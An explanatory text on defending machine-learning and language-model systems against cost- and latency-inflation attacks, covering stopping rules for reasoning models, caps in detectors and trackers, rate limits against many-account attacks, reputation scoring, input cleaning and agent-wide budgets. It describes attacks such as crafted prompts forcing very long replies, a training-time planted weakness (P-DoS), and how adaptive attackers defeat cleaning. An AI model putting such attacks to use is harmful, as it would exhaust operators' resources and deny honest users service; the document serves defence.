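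*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. The model stops when its confidence in a provisional answer is high enough, or when that confidence isn't rising fast enough for the number of tokens used. The second threshold matters for unanswerable or very hard questions. When at least half of the test questions were beyond the model, many runs never reached the first threshold and continued to the token maximum.

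The operator sets the thresholds with a sample of questions whose answers are known. For the first threshold, the guarantee has the form

probability that (share of questions stopped with a wrong answer ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, there is at least a 90 percent chance that, at the chosen threshold, the model stops confidently on a wrong answer in no more than 5 percent of cases. The formula doesn't limit the number of tokens, and the method still assumes a maximum budget.

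It also assumes that later questions resemble the sample, and an attacker would want to send ones that don't. Even without an attacker, when Dong and colleagues calibrated their rules on one set of test questions and used them on another, the rules lost more correct answers than the permitted 5 percent in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new questions fixed this every time. Wang and colleagues' error limits held when they switched between mathematics and science questions, but their second threshold had problems when the sample contained short reasoning and the test needed long reasoning.

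A fixed token budget can save almost as many tokens as a learned stopping rule. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Dong and colleagues found that the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5 percent of tokens and the learned rule 22.7 percent. The gap varied widely between combinations. For Qwen3-32B on elementary arithmetic, the learned rule saved 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget, but on a set of multiple-choice questions it saved 14.3 points less.

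Developers can also use training or prompting to make a model reason less. AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach models to skip reasoning on easy questions. CORE leaves the model unchanged and specifies the stages of reasoning in the prompt. Dong and colleagues note that evaluations of such methods report average accuracy and token use but give no bound on the risk. Even if training cuts the average reply from 1,000 tokens to 500, a crafted prompt may still produce a reply of 30,000.

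### Limits on entry and limits on exit

A cap can restrict what enters a computationally intensive stage or what leaves it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call these admission caps and emission caps. An admission cap always limits the stage's own work, but an emission cap does so only if the stage can stop as soon as it reaches the limit.

Suppose an object detector passes 10,000 non-overlapping boxes to non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicates. Comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons. Admitting only the 1,000 most confident boxes reduces that to about 500,000. Admitting all 10,000 but keeping only the best 300 takes at most 3 million comparisons if the software stops once it has kept 300. But the standard software, as in the EVADE tests, finishes all the comparisons before it applies the limit, so the limit doesn't reduce their number.

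In text generation, the two kinds of cap are the same because the software can stop after any token. Reading the input takes separate computation and needs its own limit.

A time limit is another option. One popular detection package abandons the remaining images in a batch when processing takes too long. This limits the delay, but one slow image can leave other images in its batch without results.

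### TrackShield

The SlowTrack attack shows why the position of a cap matters. It gets around a limit on boxes per frame by filling the tracker's list of remembered objects over many frames. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the limit inside the tracker, which matches remembered objects with new boxes in three rounds. They set the limits slightly above what 99 percent of ordinary frames needed. In the main test, at most 24 objects and 20 boxes could enter the first round, 4 and 19 the second, and 2 and 4 the third:

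24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 possible pairs per frame

Without the limits, a list of about 1,700 objects and 500 new boxes could produce some 850,000 pairs.

TrackShield also has an alarm for unusual growth in the list. When it goes off, the software limits how many new objects can be added and, if the alarm persists, deletes suspicious ones. The table shows the results on a small processor of the kind used in vehicles and robots.

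| Condition | Average objects on list | Average tracking time | Frames that took over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, alarm responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, entry limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The entry limits alone removed 91 percent of the tracking time, but most frames still missed the 50-millisecond deadline because the rest of the system had already used most of that time. The list also kept growing because the objects that the limits had kept out of the matching never expired. These objects made up almost all of the list, and the software had to keep storing and updating them.

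Deleting objects solved that problem, but under attack the defended tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real object appearances, compared with 8,263 without the defence. The software deletes an object that meets two of three conditions: it is new, it has few matches, or its confidence is low. Every new object meets the first two, so during a sustained alarm the software deletes all new objects, real or phantom. Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but poor result still gives other software a chance to detect the problem and respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the car acting on outdated information about the road.

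The defence also makes tracking worse when there is no attack. At the normal alarm setting, a standard tracking score fell from 57.57 to 56.51. At the most sensitive setting, it fell to 17.43 because the alarm went off on almost every frame.

On a second tracker, BoT-SORT, the defence only reduced the time per frame from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds. About 10.85 of those seconds were spent comparing the objects' appearance, which happens before the entry limits apply. The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers couldn't push the number of pairs above the limit, but they could target steps the limit doesn't cover, such as the appearance comparison.

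### A shared limit against many accounts

For confidence gates, Gu and colleagues propose a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many pictures the large model will process for each sender. Each sender has an allowance of 5 requests that refills at 0.69 requests a second, so a sender can use the large model at most 5 + 0.69W times in W seconds, or 46 times in one minute.

An attacker can get around this with more accounts. In the test, 250 accounts each sent the large model one request every ten seconds, far below the individual limit, but 25 requests a second in total. Bounded Escalation therefore reserves half the places in the queue for logged-in users and serves them first. An optional shared allowance limits all other users together to 20 + 14.95W requests in W seconds, or 917 in a minute, however many accounts they have.

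The table shows the simulated results under the 250-account attack. Both p99 columns cover honest users only.

| Defence | p99, logged-in users | p99, all honest users | Honest requests rejected, users not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Individual limits only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without shared allowance | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
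| Bounded Escalation with shared allowance | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Priority alone protected logged-in users by making everyone else wait longer. Reserving places in the queue, without the other rules, about halved the p99 latency for all honest users, to 878 milliseconds. Adding the shared allowance to Bounded Escalation cut it to 85 milliseconds, but raised the rejection rate for those who weren't logged in from 2.8 to 52.1 percent. The latency figure excludes rejected requests, which get the small model's answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that, with those answers included, the defence lowered accuracy for all honest users from 89.7 to 85.5 percent.

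An operator can accept slower responses in exchange for fewer rejections. In a shorter series of simulations, an allowance that refilled at 32 requests a second reduced rejections to about 3 percent, but the p99 latency for all honest users went back up to about 1.5 seconds. At the original rate, the shared allowance alone did almost as well as the full defence, with a p99 latency of 94 milliseconds compared with 87 and nearly the same share of rejections. The other rules mainly helped logged-in users when the shared allowance was generous.

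Gu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the rules and used up to 2,500 accounts, kept each account close to its individual limit, or sent requests in bursts. The p99 latency for logged-in users stayed below 90 milliseconds in every case. Disguising the requests gains the attacker little because the defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks. But it assumes that attackers can't get hold of logged-in accounts. The simulation also had only one server for the large model.

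### Detecting costly requests

If an operator could identify attackers, honest users wouldn't have to share their limits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, try to do this for language models by giving each user a reputation score. After each reply, the software compares measurements such as running time, memory use and length with those of ordinary requests. Users whose requests look like attacks lose reputation and wait longer. They also get a lower soft limit on reply length:

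soft limit = shortest + (reputation ÷ starting reputation) × (longest − shortest)

"Longest" is the system's cap, and "shortest" is twice the average length of an ordinary reply. With a cap of 8,192 tokens and an average reply of 300, a user at half the starting reputation has a soft limit of 600 + 0.5 × (8,192 − 600) = 4,396 tokens. Past that point, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the reply repeats itself, but doesn't cut the reply off.

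Zhang and colleagues report that the system could serve honest users up to 500 percent better during an attack. But under the formula, a new user's soft limit equals the full cap, and the software can evaluate a request only after the request has used the computation. An attacker with many new accounts could therefore get at least one long reply from each. Individual limits had the same weakness against the 250 accounts.

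They also tested eight other defences against three attacks, and none worked on every model against all three. A filter for improbable wording, for example, stopped two of the attacks but failed against the third, AutoDoS, on every model. Having the model inspect incoming prompts worked against AutoDoS but not against P-DoS, in which the attacker plants the weakness during training and the prompt may look harmless. Monitors also missed nearly all the attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

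### Cleaning and training against attackers who adapt

Input cleaning alters a picture slightly, for example by compressing it, to try to destroy the attacker's changes. In early results described in the survey, a method called DefQ restored early exits for more than 85 percent of pictures attacked with DeepSloth, and randomly resizing pictures cut by 90 percent the time one attacked detector spent removing duplicate boxes.

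These attackers hadn't prepared for the cleaning. In the GateDrain study, strong JPEG compression worked best of the twelve cleaning settings tested against an attacker who ignored the cleaning. It lowered the share of attacked pictures that went to the large model from 99.9 to 85.6 percent. None of the twelve settings helped once the attacker included the cleaning in the search for pixel changes.

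An attacker needs only standard techniques to adapt the attack. Compression rounds values off, which makes it hard to calculate how a small pixel change affects the result. The attacker therefore does this calculation as if the compression had changed nothing. If the cleaning is random, the attacker averages over several random versions at each step.

Cleaning also affected honest users' pictures. It reduced the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and sent up to 7.5 points more of their pictures to the large model, adding some of the extra work the defence was meant to prevent.

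Adversarial training has worked better in some tests. The survey reports that this training raised one attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames a second. An attack on an early-exit version of the language model BERT had pushed the average exit to layer 11.49. Training brought it back to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the normal level, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Training failed against WAFFLE's slow inputs and only partly protected the image classifiers attacked with DeepSloth, so success against one attack doesn't show that a model will resist another. Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences in their survey gives comprehensive protection.

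### What to do when the limit is reached

A cap stops the computation, but the system still has to handle the unfinished request. Each fallback has a drawback, and an attacker may trigger the cap on purpose to cause that harm.

| Fallback | Cost to honest users | What an attacker may want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | More wrong answers | An error at a chosen moment |
| Refuse | No answer | A service that turns people away |
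| Use a weaker answer | Lower accuracy | A system that relies on its weaker model |
| Ask a person | Delay and wages | Reviewers with no time for real cases |

The survey gives an example of the second row. Some safety tools check whether a model's answer would stay the same after small changes to the input, and decline to answer if they can't confirm that it would. An attacker who sends inputs that always fail the check can deny people the service without slowing it down.

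A filter that caps its analysis of each message can be abused whether it allows or blocks messages that reach the cap. If it allows them, attackers can get harmful messages through by making them take too long to analyse. If it blocks them, attackers can get someone else's harmless document blocked by planting text in it that takes too long to analyse.

Human review can also run out of capacity. Suppose four reviewers can each handle 30 cases an hour, and the team normally receives 60 an hour. If an attacker adds 100 cases an hour, the reviewers fall behind by 40 an hour. After eight hours, 320 cases are waiting, and clearing them would take all four reviewers nearly three hours even if no more arrived.

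The fallback must also take little computation, or reaching the cap will trigger more of the work the cap was meant to prevent. In Bounded Escalation, the fallback is the answer the small model has already produced before the software calls the large one. Retrying every unfinished reply with a larger model would instead add computation each time the cap was reached.

### One budget for the whole task

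Several caps that are reasonable separately can still allow an enormous total, because they multiply. Suppose an agent can make 25 model calls, each reply can have up to 4,000 tokens, the agent can start ten helpers with the same limits, and the software can try each agent's run up to three times. Eleven agents with three attempts each make 33 runs, and the maximum output is

33 × 25 × 4,000 = 3.3 million tokens

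The input is larger because the model processes the whole conversation again at every call. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each reply adds 4,000, the formula from *Persistent Billable State* gives 1.25 million input tokens per run, or about 41 million for all 33. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the task costs about $115 without exceeding any of its caps. That is about 2,400 times as much as an ordinary task with five calls and 400-token replies, which would cost about 5 cents.

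A task-wide budget avoids this by charging every call, helper and retry to the same account. A $1 budget would cap the task at about 20 times the cost of an ordinary one. The budget should cover input, output and any paid tools, since an attacker can shift the work to whatever it leaves out.

The software also has to reserve money before each call, rather than subtract the cost afterwards. At these prices, a call with 50,000 input tokens and a reply of up to 4,000 could cost 14 cents. If the account has 14 cents left and ten helpers check it at the same moment, they could spend $1.40 between them. If the first helper reserves the 14 cents, the other nine have to stop. The software can return whatever the call doesn't use. It should also hold back enough for a final answer, so that the system can still report what it found if a task runs out of money.

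A task-wide budget doesn't limit the number of tasks. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could start one task on each and cost the operator $1,000, so the operator also needs a limit across accounts. That limit may turn away honest users, as the shared allowance in Bounded Escalation did.
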